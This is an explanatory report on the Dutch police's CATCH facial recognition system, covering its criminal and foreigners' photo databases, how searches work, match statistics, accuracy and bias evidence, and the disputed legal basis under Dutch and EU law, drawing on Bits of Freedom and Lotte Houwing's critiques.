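# Lotte Houwing and Bits of Freedom on Dutch police facial recognition and the CATCH database

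## What is CATCH, and whose faces are in it?

CATCH is the facial recognition system the Dutch police use to try to identify unknown people. Software compares a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs, and police experts then judge the closest matches. The name stands for Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning, or central automatic technology for recognition, and the police have used the system since late 2016. The photographs are in two separate databases. The criminal database holds photographs of suspects and convicted people. The foreigners' database holds copies of photographs that people from outside the European Union had to provide for immigration purposes, whether or not anyone has ever suspected them of a crime.

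The immigration photographs drew criticism as soon as the broadcaster NOS reported the launch, on 16 December 2016. Daphne van der Kroft of Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation in Amsterdam, objected that the collection "includes photographs of innocent people" (DutchNews, *Dutch police start using facial recognition techniques, database has 800,000 photos*, 2016). In the same report, Nico van Eijk, a professor of information law, worried about what critics now mostly call function creep, the gradual use of data or a technology for purposes beyond the original one.

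Lotte Houwing is a researcher and policy advisor at Bits of Freedom, where she leads the work on government surveillance. Her profile on about:intel, a website on surveillance policy, mentions a background in philosophy and law and a focus on the secret services; she publishes on police technology "when she finds time". Two texts on the subject carry her name, and neither is mainly about CATCH. *Stop the Creep of Biometric Surveillance Technology* (Houwing, 2020), an essay for the European Data Protection Law Review, argued against scanning faces in public space. It mentions the criminal database in half a sentence, as evidence that police forces tend to collect as many faces as they can. *Tip Bits of Freedom gezichtsherkenning politie, positie intern toezicht* (Houwing, 2024) is a letter she signed on behalf of Bits of Freedom and sent on 22 March 2024 to the Data Protection Authority, the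 independent Dutch privacy regulator. It objected chiefly to newer police tools that operate alongside CATCH, and added that police facial recognition has no explicit legal basis. Bits of Freedom's 2019 report *Het ware gezicht van gezichtsherkenningstechnologie*, which is not Houwing's own work, has a whole chapter on CATCH.

### How a search works

A search begins with a picture from a security camera, a police bodycam or a bystander. Security Management's *Politie spoort verdachten op gezichtsherkenning* quoted John Riemen, who heads the police's Centre for Biometrics, as saying at the launch that the police may submit an image only if it shows a suspect, so they may not run a crowd through the database. Detectives cannot use CATCH themselves and must send a request to Riemen's centre. Ferdinand Grapperhaus, then minister of justice and security, told the lower house of parliament in 2019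 that thirty authorised experts there had access and that a search of the criminal database needs no permission from a judge, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 3932* (2019).

An expert at the centre first checks whether the image is good enough. In 2023 the experts rejected 660 of the 1,693 images from Dutch investigations for poor quality, according to the police's annual figures, *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*. A blurred face or a bad camera angle is enough to end the search.

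If the image passes, the software converts the face into numbers. Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, who succeeded Grapperhaus, explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 1943* (2023) that CATCH compares these "biometric values", not the photographs. Her examples were the size of the eyes, mouth, nose and ears and the distances between them. Modern face recognition software mostly learns for itself what to measure, so her list is better read as an illustration than a specification. CATCH holds the same sort of numbers for every stored photograph. The software, which the police buy from the company IDEMIA, scores how closely each stored set matches the new one and lists the highest-scoring candidates. Because the list shows the closest matches in the database, it can include convincing lookalikes even when the person in the picture is not in the database.

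An expert then goes through the list and compares the faces by eye. If one candidate looks right, that photograph and the original image go to two other experts, who independently compare details such as ear shape, eye sockets, wrinkles and skin discolorations. Each picks a conclusion from a fixed list. In his November 2019 letter on safeguards, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2019), Grapperhaus wrote that the strongest conclusion available is "many similarities"; the experts never declare that two pictures show the same person. When the two disagree, the centre reports the more cautious conclusion. A strong resemblance after these checks counts as a match, but detectives may treat it only as a lead and must back it up with other evidence.

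The current entry in the government's national Algorithm Register, *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*, agrees with the 2019 letter on this core procedure and labels CATCH a high-risk AI system. It also describes a step that is not in the letter, in which a colleague reviews the candidate list again if the first expert finds nobody, without knowing that result. The police may have added this check since 2019, or Grapperhaus may have left it out. The second review reduces the chance of missing a true match, while the cautious reporting rule protects people from a false one. The entry is also broader about whom the police may look for, covering unknown witnesses and victims as well as suspects. Both documents come from the government side and describe the procedure as designed. Neither includes figures on how often the experts disagree, which would be more informative.

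### One face, many faces, live faces

The term facial recognition covers activities that differ a good deal in how many people they involve. When detectives already have a suspect, experts can compare that person's photograph with the image from the crime scene. This one-to-one comparison involves nobody else. (Unlocking a phone with one's face is the automated version.) When there is no suspect, the police use CATCH to run a one-to-many search, which compares the image with everybody in the database. Live recognition goes further still, because cameras feed the software continuously and it processes the face of everyone who walks past.

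In June 2019 Grapperhaus told parliament that Dutch services did not yet use such technology, but in September his written answers described CATCH. When the MP Kathalijne Buitenweg confronted him with the contradiction in November, he replied in the letter to the Tweede Kamer that it was a misunderstanding, because the June debate had been about live recognition through a wide network of cameras. He wrote that CATCH is used afterwards, and only with a concrete reason.

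A CATCH search does differ from live scanning, because it follows an incident and concerns a particular person in the footage. But the use of CATCH still extends to public space. The police also submit stills from street cameras, as Grapperhaus had acknowledged in October in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 584* (2019).

### The criminal database

Most photographs in the criminal database are taken at a police station, where an identification kiosk records a suspect's face and fingerprints and sends them simultaneously to the police systems and to Justid, the justice ministry's information service. Justid keeps the central register of suspects and convicts that supplies CATCH, which the police run.

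A person can be in CATCH without having been convicted. The police must photograph anyone they suspect of an offence that allows pre-trial detention, broadly those with a maximum sentence of four years or more. For lighter offences, they may do so only when they doubt the suspect's identity. Photographs from before October 2010 can be of people suspected of something quite minor, because the older law had no such threshold. Grapperhaus told the Tweede Kamer that nobody enters the database without having been a suspect. That is true at the time the police take the picture, but it doesn't cover how the case ended.

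The early counts of the database come from journalists and from Grapperhaus. DutchNews' *Police remove 218,000 photos from facial recognition database* (2021) gives a count of photographs for the end of 2020, but not of people. After that, the police report both in their *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2021* and *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2022*.

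| Date | People | Photographs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | about 800,000 faces | no separate count | DutchNews |
| September 2019 | 1.3 million | no count | Tweede Kamer |
| End of 2020 | no count | more than 2.65 million | DutchNews |
| December 2021 | 1,579,149 | 2,759,975 | Politie |
| December 2022 | 1,624,117 | 2,695,140 | Politie |
| December 2023 | 868,900 | no count | Politie |

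The count therefore fell by some 755,000 people, or 46%, within a single year. The police gave no reason for this in their 2023 figures. A switch from counting photographs to counting people cannot explain the fall, since the police counted suspects and convicts in both years. They may have deleted many photographs that they had kept too long, which would fit the history of the database. They may also have left old records behind when changing systems, since Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten* mentions that a new algorithm came into use at the end of 2023. Both explanations are guesses. The same article covers the searches and matches of 2024 but not the size of the database, and no later count has come to light.

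Houwing's 2020 essay makes one claim about CATCH, that the criminal database included 1.4 million people, "1 in every 12 citizens". Her source was an RTL Nieuws broadcast from that January. About 17.4 million people lived in the Netherlands at the time, so the database was as large as a twelfth of the population. But the people in it were not all Dutch citizens, and some will have left the country or died, so it did not contain one in every twelve residents either. A member of parliament had also mistaken everyone in the database for Dutch in 2019, when he asked about 1.3 million Dutch people and Grapperhaus answered that they were of various nationalities. With the count of December 2023, the ratio is about one in twenty-one.

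### Photographs that should have gone

The size of the database matters more because for years the police did not reliably remove people who no longer belonged in it, and the government knew this. The rules require the police to delete a photograph once its subject stops being a suspect, for instance after an acquittal or a dropped case, unless that person has an earlier conviction or another open case.

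Part of the trouble was that more than one legal deadline could apply to the same picture. A decree sets retention periods of 20 to 80 years for photographs in the justice ministry's register, while the Police Data Act sets its own periods for police files. In September 2019 Grapperhaus called the resulting confusion undesirable, but told the Tweede Kamer that the police could comply with the letter of the law only through a crude selection that would also destroy data useful in cold cases. He preferred to accept the shortcoming for the time being and have the police restrict access. He gave no number when asked how many of the 1.3 million people were innocent, and referred back to the cold cases when asked why the police did not remove suspects who turned out to be innocent.

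This argument has some force as a defence of long retention for convicted people, but very little for somebody with an acquittal and a clean record. Anyone's photograph might one day solve an old case, and nobody in the government was proposing to keep everyone's. Grapperhaus partly conceded the point in October, when he wrote to the Tweede Kamer that overdue retention poses a risk to people's rights and freedoms. But he did not regard it as a data breach, so the police had no duty to report it to the Data Protection Authority or to the people concerned.

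The news site NU.nl tried to measure the problem in March 2021, and the trade magazine Security Management summarised its findings. In the nine years after the 2010 law came into force, courts acquitted 71,000 people of offences for which the police have to take a photograph, and prosecutors settled with another 106,000. Over the same period Justid handled only about 16,200 requests for removal and approved 92.8% of them. Some of the remaining 160,000 or so people had earlier convictions, and some acquittals went to appeal, so not all of their photographs were wrongly kept. Still, the high approval rate suggests that many of the others would have qualified for removal had anyone reviewed their files. The police could not say which people were rightly in the database, and acknowledged serious doubt about tens of thousands. Riemen told NU.nl that the police had known from the start that CATCH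 would probably include people who did not belong there. The police also kept no statistics on whether photographs that Justid removed from its register were then deleted from CATCH.

On 23 July 2021 the police announced that they had removed 218,000 photographs during 2020, about one in thirteen. DutchNews could not establish how many people that involved. But a year later the total was higher than before, at nearly 2.76 million. The Algorithm Register still lists "people who were suspected but not prosecuted" among those whose biometric data the underlying system holds. That system also stores fingerprints, so the entry doesn't show whether these people's faces can still be searched.

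### The foreigners' database

The other collection stems from a decision the government made in 2015 in response to the Paris attacks. It chose to make all the photographs in its immigration register, the Basisvoorziening Vreemdelingen, available for facial comparison in criminal investigations. David van Weel, the minister of asylum and migration, described the decision in a letter to the senate, *Verkenning technische inrichting CATCH-vreemdelingen* (Van Weel, 2025), and explained that the register itself cannot run such comparisons. The police therefore receive a copy of every photograph with part of the personal data, such as name, date of birth and nationality, and add the biometric values that CATCH needs.

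In 2023 Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told the Tweede Kamer that she, not the police, was responsible for this copy as minister of justice and security, and that the police searched it on her ministry's behalf because the ministry had neither the software nor the experts. The minister of asylum and migration has since taken over that responsibility. The police have much narrower access to this copy than to the criminal database. An investigating judge has to give written permission, and the experts searched it only twice in 2022. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius also said that the database has no relation to the criminal justice system until a search yields a match. That is hard to reconcile with the internal memo attached to Van Weel's letter, in which his officials wrote that the copy serves only to investigate and prosecute crimes. Van Weel himself conceded that it lacks a legal basis.

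Its size became widely known in February 2023, when RTL Nieuws reported that it contained 8 million photographs. These show at least 6.5 million people, since some appear more than once. According to NL Times' *Millions of passport photos of innocent foreigners in face database*, photographs are copied automatically when people have them taken for, say, a residence permit, and nobody tells them. Utrecht University's *Expats, asylum seekers and foreign students in biometric police database* describes the people in the database as the three groups in its title. They cannot all still be foreigners living in the Netherlands, because fewer than 3 million of the country's residents in 2023 were born abroad. Many must have moved away, become Dutch, or applied for a visa and never settled. It is unclear how long their photographs are kept. The Council of State, the government's legal adviser, has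 urged the government to set retention periods for the copies in law.

At the end of 2022 the foreigners' database held four times as many people as the criminal one, and after an unexplained drop in 2023 the ratio would be more than seven to one. Some people will be in both. Fieke Jansen, who studied police technology at Cardiff University, told RTL Nieuws that if the people in the foreigners' database had done something wrong, they would have been in the criminal one.

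## Does CATCH work well enough to justify its use?

Houwing does not think working well would be enough to justify facial recognition. In her 2020 essay on scanning faces in public space, she wrote that the technology is less accurate for women, transgender and non-binary people and people of colour, who therefore run a higher risk of misidentification. She called concern about this completely legitimate and thought it unclear whether anyone could solve the problem. But she called the technology itself "discriminatory by design", because its purpose is to identify and profile people in order to treat them differently, and because governments use it in societies that are already unequal. On this view, even error-free software could worsen that inequality.

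This is why she distrusted a moratorium, a temporary halt until the most pressing problems are solved. A halt imposed because of errors ends once politicians find the error rate acceptable, but she thought that facial recognition, except for unlocking a phone, may be "more dangerous, the better it works". She also feared that companies would use the time to lobby, while citizens tired of repeated campaigns and stopped believing that their voice mattered. A government could instead make the end of a moratorium depend on new legislation, but she worried that calling for new rules might imply that existing law allows face surveillance.

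Her argument fits live scanning better than it fits CATCH. A flawless live system could follow everyone through a city, whereas a flawless CATCH would name only the person in the picture, and only if they were in the database, which would be better for everyone who might now turn up as a lookalike. Two parts of her reasoning do apply to CATCH. Poor image quality currently limits what the police can search, so better software would let them use more footage from street cameras. Police also use a system more when it works well. The number of images from Dutch investigations rose by 84% between 2022 and 2024, while matches became far more common. But more leads in assault and burglary cases are hardly a danger in themselves, so whether wider use is a problem depends largely on what the searches achieve.

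### What the matches are worth

In a speech at the European Parliament in November 2022, published as *A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential*, Bits of Freedom said that the Dutch police run around 1,000 searches a year and find a match in about 10% of cases. It said the police could not show how far CATCH helps investigations, or whether they could have identified the same people in a less intrusive way, and called this "a textbook example of disproportionality". Bits of Freedom did not name the speaker, and nothing confirms that it was Houwing.

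We can check the first half of the argument against the annual figures, which cover images from Dutch investigations. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Year | Images submitted | Unsuitable | Matches | Share of all images | Share of suitable images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,046 | 203 | 112 | 10.7% | 13.3% | Politie |
| 2021 | 1,320 | 407 | 104 | 7.9% | 11.4% | Politie |
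| 2022 | 1,098 | 467 | 130 | 11.8% | 20.6% | Politie |
| 2023 | 1,693 | 660 | 424 | 25.0% | 41.0% | Politie |
| 2024 | 2,022 | 1,138 | 499 | 24.7% | 56.4% | Security Management |

The two numbers in the speech were roughly right at the time but are now out of date. The speech should also have said "images submitted" instead of "searches", because the experts never run unsuitable images through the database. No figures for 2025 have been found.

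The police gave no reason for the jump in 2023. Security Management credits a new algorithm for the better results of 2024, but the police introduced it only at the end of 2023, too late to explain most of that year's rise. Detectives may have sent in better pictures, or pictures of suspects who were more likely to have a record. The same experts handle requests from abroad, where the match rate barely changed, from 2 matches among 28 suitable images in 2022 to 8 among 139 in 2023. This suggests that the jump came from the Dutch images rather than the software, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

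The effect of the new algorithm in 2024 is also easy to overstate. The trade magazine compares a match rate of 56% with 20% two years earlier, but both are shares of suitable images. In 2024 the experts rejected more than half of the images they received, against 39% the year before. If the experts had become stricter, or the pictures worse, the remaining searches would have been more likely to succeed with any software. Matches did not rise as a share of all the images detectives submitted.

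The police got their highest number of matches in 2024, though they started the year with little more than half as many people in the criminal database as at the end of 2022. This bears on proportionality more directly than the match rate does, because the police evidently did not need the records of the other 755,000 people to find more suspects than before.

The government's case for CATCH is mostly practical. According to the Algorithm Register, nobody can compare large numbers of faces by hand, and an automated search is faster, raises the chance of finding a suspect and so makes society safer. Many investigations start with few leads, and when detectives have only a face from a security camera, one usable lead for every four images is a good result. In 2019, an MP asked for a statistical analysis of the database's usefulness and necessity. Grapperhaus referred the Tweede Kamer to the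 legislative history of the central photo register and added that just over 8% of cases in 2018 had produced a match, and so a starting point for further investigation.

That figure counts leads and doesn't show what became of them. The police also publish a selection of the offences for which detectives requested a search. According to Politie, the 2021 selection ranged from murder and terrorism to WhatsApp fraud and car break-ins, but it gave no numbers for each offence. A system that mainly solves murders would be much easier to justify than one that mainly solves bank card thefts, and the published figures are consistent with either.

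A comparison with less intrusive methods is also missing. One-to-one comparison, for example, needs a name to start from, which can come from a tip-off or a colleague who recognises the person, according to Politie's *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (2024), a technical explanation from the Centre for Biometrics. It is unknown how often this would have been enough in the cases that went to CATCH. Not every alternative is less intrusive. Broadcasting a suspect's picture shows their face to the whole country, even though it involves no database.

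The second half of Bits of Freedom's argument still holds, but it does not prove that CATCH is disproportionate. The missing evidence could favour the police. It would not be hard to collect, because the centre registers every request, and investigating teams could report, for a sample of matches, whether the lead was right, whether they already had the name from another source, and how the case ended. The police, not their critics, should collect this evidence, since the law requires them to show that they need such sensitive data.

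### How false matches arise

A search that ends without a match is not always an error, so a match rate of 25% does not mean that CATCH is wrong 75% of the time. The person may not be in the database, in which case finding nobody is correct, or the software or the experts may have missed the resemblance. The police count both outcomes as "not recognised", and they count false matches as matches. Calculating an error rate would require knowing who the people in the pictures really were. A match also does not always lead to a conviction, because detectives may find that the person has an alibi, or prosecutors may drop the case.

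In December 2024 David van Weel, then minister of justice and security, answered MPs who had asked how many people the police arrest or question each year because of a false match. His reply, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024), repeated the counts for 2023 but gave no number for false matches, and he did not say whether the police keep one.

The larger the database, the more lookalikes a search produces. If, to take an invented error rate, the software wrongly rated one face in every 100,000 as similar enough to show to an expert, a search of the 868,900 people in the criminal database at the end of 2023 would yield about 9 false candidates, and a search of the 8 million photographs in the foreigners' database about 80. Over the 1,033 searches of 2023, the experts would have had to reject about 9,000 lookalikes from the criminal database alone. A year earlier,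 when that database held 1.6 million people, each search would have yielded 16 false candidates, so removing people from the database reduces errors much as improving the software does.

The real rate depends on the image and the settings. Bits of Freedom reported in 2019 that CATCH users can choose a minimum similarity and the number of results. A high minimum keeps most lookalikes off the list but will sometimes exclude the right person.

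The experts' job is to reject these false candidates. An ear of the wrong shape or a missing scar can rule out a candidate the software ranked first. Their working method has some sensible features. Politie explains that they see only faces and reference numbers, not names, birth dates or arrest records. Before a search, they can correct the software if, for example, it has misplaced the eyes. If the two experts who make the final comparison reach very different conclusions, a manager looks for a procedural error, and if there is one, two new experts start again.

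But experts cannot recover detail that a blurred picture doesn't contain. The software is also designed to pick out the closest lookalikes, so the experts face the hardest comparisons. Having two experts judge independently helps against carelessness, but it is less help against a misleading camera angle, because both see the same picture. The centre acknowledges that human comparison can still lead to errors. Much therefore depends on whether detectives treat a reported match as a lead. Van Weel made this slightly less clear by telling the Tweede Kamer that a match provides "supporting evidence", while under the centre's own document it may not be used as direct evidence.

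Two British cases show the risk of relying on human review. In *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026), Mark Wilding describes how Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, spent ten hours in a cell in January 2026 over a burglary in a town he had never visited. Facial recognition software had suggested him as a match, and officers had compared the images themselves before arresting him. The police had his photograph because they had wrongly suspected him in 2021 and kept it after releasing him without charge. Wilding also reports that police in South Wales paid damages to a Black man whom they had arrested although he was only 32nd on the list of candidates.

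The British check is looser than the Dutch one. In Britain, a trained operator reviews the results and passes a match to the investigating officer, who knows the case, whereas the Dutch experts work blind and in pairs. These arrests are therefore weak evidence of how often the Dutch procedure fails. But they are evidence against the idea that human review is a sufficient safeguard whatever the quality of the software.

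### Who bears the errors

No accuracy test of CATCH on Dutch police images has come to light, and what the police and the minister published in 2024 does not include one. When the MPs asked Van Weel whether error margins were the same for all skin colours and sexes, he answered that experts make the final judgement and referred the Tweede Kamer to an evaluation of an IDEMIA model by the American standards institute NIST. The police had bought the algorithms ready-trained and were still setting up their own additional quality check, so eight years after CATCH came into use, he could not yet say what margin would be acceptable. The police describe the software as among the best in the world, including at treating people of different descent, race and gender alike, but give no figures.

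The closest thing to an independent test is the UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (October 2025), which covers software from CATCH's supplier, though not necessarily the version the Dutch police use. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 photographs. In all 3,513 searches for somebody who was in the database, the software ranked the right person first. Over a range of settings, it also returned no false candidates when the volunteer was not in the database, and so showed no differences between groups. Even at a setting loose enough for 5% of such searches to return a false candidate, the software did far better than the invented rate above, which would give nearly two false candidates per search in a database of that size.

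This is good evidence that, at least for good photographs, developers can largely remove the errors that Houwing was unsure anyone could fix. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, whereas Dutch detectives send in stills from security cameras. The experts rejected more than half of those stills in 2024, and the test provides little evidence of how well the software works on the poorer images they accept.

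The difference that software and settings make is plain from the laboratory's test of the older system with which British police search their national database after the fact. In National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), at a setting that found the right person in 99% of searches, the share of searches that wrongly returned a candidate when the person was not in the database was as follows:

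| Group | Searches with a false candidate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Such an error mostly harms people in the database who resemble the person in the picture, and in these tests false candidates mostly belonged to the same group as that person. At the strictest setting tested, the software returned no false candidates for any group, but it also failed to return the right person more often. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces knew of the bias and still lobbied for a looser setting, because the more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects. Neither Van Weel's answers nor the police's technical explanation includes the settings of CATCH, and without them a good score for the software would be of limited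 use.

Britain's next steps resemble what Houwing feared from a moratorium. The government asked for an inspection and bought a new algorithm that, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. It was working towards a technical solution to the bias while the police continued to run around 25,000 searches a month.

Better software would also not remove the inequality that comes from whose pictures are used. The National Physical Laboratory found that the mix of people in the submitted pictures can affect who ends up on the candidate list more than bias in the algorithm does. The composition of the database matters in the same way, and the foreigners' database is the extreme case. Everyone in it gave a photograph as a foreigner from outside the European Union, so every false candidate from it will be one of these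 people, even if the software is equally accurate for all groups. The database was still in use in May 2026, and experts quoted in Vrij Nederland's *Overheid schendt eigen wet en verzamelt miljoenen pasfoto's* (2026) say that its continued use sustains systemic discrimination. It was searched only twice in 2022, so few people can have come under suspicion this way that year, but millions of migrants run a risk that most Dutch citizens do not.

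## Does Dutch law allow these searches?

In her March 2024 letter to the Data Protection Authority, Houwing called the police's use of facial recognition undemocratic. She wrote that it had no explicit legal basis and that neither society nor parliament had debated whether, and in which cases, the police should use it. The government had already accepted that there was no explicit legal basis. Eleven days earlier, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had told the Tweede Kamer that this did not mean there was no legal basis, and that the police could rely on the Police Act and the Police Data Act.

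Houwing's point about debate needs some qualification. MPs had been asking about CATCH since 2019, and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius could list four sets of written answers and several letters to show that ministers had kept them informed. But the questions mostly followed news about a system the police were already using, and parliament never got to vote on a law setting out when the police may search by face. In April 2023, Amnesty & Bits of Freedom (2023) asked MPs to press the minister for safeguards and a legal basis before the police took any further steps.

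Storing a photograph, converting it into biometric values and searching everyone's values for one face are separate acts, and a law can permit one without the others. The existing laws are therefore enough only if they cover all three. The power to keep photographs of suspects on file does not obviously include the power to measure every face in the file and search them all for each new case.

### What EU law demands

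The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 sets the standard for the police. Under Article 10, they may process biometric data to identify people only if this is strictly necessary and the law provides for it.

The EU Court of Justice explained the requirement on 26 January 2023, in a Bulgarian case about taking photographs, fingerprints and DNA from suspects. *Modernisering Wetboek van Strafvordering*, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's advice to the government of 3 March 2025, sets out the ruling. The Bulgarian law applied to everyone suspected of an intentional offence that prosecutors can pursue without a complaint from the victim. The Court held that such a rule is in principle unlawful, because it covers most suspects regardless of how serious the offence is. Suspicion alone does not make it strictly necessary to collect someone's biometric data, so the authorities must look at the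 individual case, including the circumstances of the offence, any link with other proceedings, and the suspect's record. The law must also be precise enough for both the police and the people concerned to know when and for what purposes the police may use the data. In January 2024 the Court repeated its objection to blanket collection.

### The criminal database

Ministers cite a different provision for each step. Under Article 55c of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the police must photograph people they suspect of more serious offences, and may use the photographs to investigate crimes. Once the police calculate biometric values from a photograph, it becomes a special category of police data, which they may process under Article 5 of the Police Data Act when this is unavoidable. For the search itself, the government relies on Articles 8 and 11 of the same act, which let the police compare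 police data automatically. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius set this out for the Data Protection Authority on 13 June 2024, in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Reactie op uw informatie uitvraag m.b.t. het thema Vrijheid en Veiligheid* (2024). She acknowledged that no law mentions automated facial comparison, but argued that Articles 8 and 11 do not exclude it.

The legal basis is clearest for taking the photograph and weakest for searching the database. Article 55c came into force in October 2010, six years before CATCH. In January 2022 Yeşilgöz-Zegerius herself told the Tweede Kamer that the police had not set up the photo database specifically for facial recognition, and that it could also help anyone who wanted to see with the naked eye what a person looks like. Parliament had approved a collection of photographs, and the police later added software that can search all of it.

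She answered this sort of objection by saying that the Code often describes a power without naming the technology. This is sensible, since parliament would otherwise have to amend the Code for every new device. But in the same letter to the Authority, she mentioned that Dutch law has separate articles for number plate recognition in criminal investigations and for municipal street cameras. It is hard to see why facial recognition would not need one too. The Police Act gives little support for the searches either. She wrote that its general description of police work can justify only minor intrusions on fundamental rights, and a few pages later that facial recognition can be a serious intrusion.

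The letter answered questions that the Data Protection Authority had sent on 25 April 2024, five weeks after Houwing's tip. The Authority asked whether, how and when the ministry would create a specific legal basis for facial recognition (including CATCH), mobile cameras and police monitoring of people online. Nothing shows that Houwing prompted these questions. An Authority spokesperson had already said on the news programme Nieuwsuur in January that an explicit basis was missing, and Houwing mentioned the Authority's public statements in her letter.

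On 16 May, while the ministry was working on its reply, the MP Kathmann (2024) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Kathmann* to develop a legal basis that would limit police facial recognition. She also asked it to block any expansion without such a basis and to make the police enter new uses in the Algorithm Register. She called the use of the technology a weighty political choice that requires democratically agreed rules, which is close to Houwing's argument. The minister at first left the motion to the judgement of the house, which amounts to not opposing it. A day later she wrote to the Tweede Kamer that this had been a mistake and asked for the motion to be put on hold.

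Four weeks later, she conceded much of it. In her June reply she told the Authority that it would be wise to draft a specific legal basis for after-the-fact identification too, now that her ministry was considering one for live recognition. In March she had left that question to the next cabinet. But she presented the new law as a clarification of existing rules, and the police could continue as before until it came into force.

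On 9 October 2024 Teun Struycken, state secretary in the new cabinet, wrote to parliament about facial recognition in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024). He was answering a different motion by Kathmann, about the use of the technology by public and private organisations in general, and concluded that existing and forthcoming rules met her concerns. Most of his letter explains the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which, as he noted, does not apply when the police process police data. In a footnote, he wrote that her motion on the police was settled because the government had told parliament in June that it was looking into exceptions to the European ban on live recognition. That is a narrower matter than the one Kathmann had raised, and Struycken did not mention the earlier promise about a specific basis for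 after-the-fact searches.

The Data Protection Authority's advice of March 2025 was much more critical than its earlier questions. The government's draft of a new Code of Criminal Procedure kept the substance of the rule that lets the police use suspects' photographs for investigations. The Authority concluded that this rule is no longer tenable under EU law. The duty to photograph suspects covers some sixty lighter offences as well as those above the four-year threshold, and nobody assesses whether storing a particular person's face for future investigations is strictly necessary. The Authority also pointed out that the decree on identifying suspects covers the police's fingerprint database but not the sending of photographs to CATCH, a practice the Authority knew of from parliamentary papers.

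Dutch law is narrower than the Bulgarian rule because it has a threshold based on the seriousness of the offence. The government could argue that this is the distinction the Court wanted. But the threshold is low enough to include simple theft, such as shoplifting, which carries a maximum sentence of four years in the Netherlands. The Court also asked for an assessment of the individual case, which a threshold cannot replace.

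The Authority found even less law on searching the photographs. No provision specifies the offences for which the police may search them, or who may decide to do so. The Authority thought parliament should regulate such databases by statute, and suggested a separate framework law. It also warned that courts might have to set aside provisions of the new Code if they conflict with EU law.

Both sides now agree that an explicit law would be better, but they disagree about whether the searches are lawful without one. The ministry holds that several general provisions together are sufficient, while the Authority holds that the rules for taking, storing and using the photographs all have to change. Only a court could settle this. The draft before the Council of State in October 2025 still contained the old rule, and no known bill contains the specific basis that Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had in mind.

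### The foreigners' database

In 2015, after the Paris attacks, the government's migration directorate, not parliament, made the decision that led to the foreigners' database. It did so at the request of the police leadership. Officials described this in a memo of 23 October 2025, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Indiening wetsvoorstel bestendiging bevoegdheden biometrie vreemdelingenketen bij Tweede Kamer* (2025).

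Ministers have relied on Article 107 of the Aliens Act, which allows the government to make foreigners' photographs and fingerprints available for investigating and prosecuting crimes. For fingerprints, the article requires an offence serious enough for pre-trial detention and an investigating judge's permission, which a prosecutor must request. There must also be a reasonable suspicion that the suspect is a foreigner, or the investigation must have stalled or need a quick result. The law did not apply these conditions to photographs, but the police followed them in practice.

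One of these conditions is a reasonable suspicion that the suspect is a foreigner. According to an evaluation cited by the Council of State (Raad van State, 2025), investigators consulted photographs more often than fingerprints because an image of a face would more readily give rise to that suspicion. But a face does not show nationality, and if investigators infer it from skin colour or facial features, the condition does little to protect the people it is meant for.

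After RTL Nieuws reported on the database in February 2023, the MP Songül Mutluer asked in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* of 7 February whether it broke the law. The minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, regretted the impression that the police were unlawfully storing innocent people's data, and said that Article 107 provided a clear basis. Mutluer brought up the EU Court's ruling, then less than two weeks old, and the minister promised to study it. In March she told the Tweede Kamer that the ruling did not apply, because it was about databases of suspects under the Law Enforcement Directive, whereas the foreigners' database contained no suspects and came under the GDPR.

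This defence was awkward because it treated the innocence of the people in the database as a reason why a ruling that protects suspects could not help them. It also did not remove the problem, because the GDPR has its own ban on processing biometric data. The exception for important public interests requires a basis in law and a proportionate measure.

The Council of State examined the database under those rules on 8 October 2025, in its advice on a bill about foreigners' photographs and fingerprints. The bill would make permanent the government's temporary power to take them, which was due to expire on 1 March 2026. The Council said that Article 107 allows the government to make photographs available, but that this does not necessarily mean it may copy all of them in advance, without a request about a particular person, into a separate system built for criminal investigations. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius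 had not made this distinction. The explanatory notes to the original law suggested that parliament had occasional disclosures in mind.

The Council also saw a conflict with the principle that a government should process no more data than it needs. Dutch and other EU citizens are included in such a system only if the police suspect them of an offence that allows pre-trial detention, while other foreigners can be included without any suspicion. The Council advised naming the legal basis, justifying the need and setting retention periods in law, or else changing the database or shutting it down.

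The Council advised the government not to submit the bill without changing it. The database was one reason. Another was that the immigration register did not delete data on time. An evaluation had found that it held photographs and fingerprints of people who had since become Dutch, and of EU citizens who should never have been in it. The government had promised to remove the EU citizens' data in 2019 and had still not finished. These errors also matter for CATCH, because its copies come from the register.

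### What the minister conceded

In their October memo, the officials advised the minister, by then David van Weel, to keep the database running while he looked for a solution. They told him that it lacked a clear legal basis and that keeping it running was legally questionable. They had considered adding a legal basis to the bill, but that would have required a new consultation and new advice from the Council of State, and the bill would have missed its March deadline. They also doubted that anyone could convincingly justify storing every foreigner's photograph. Shutting the database down would take time too, and the police did not want that.

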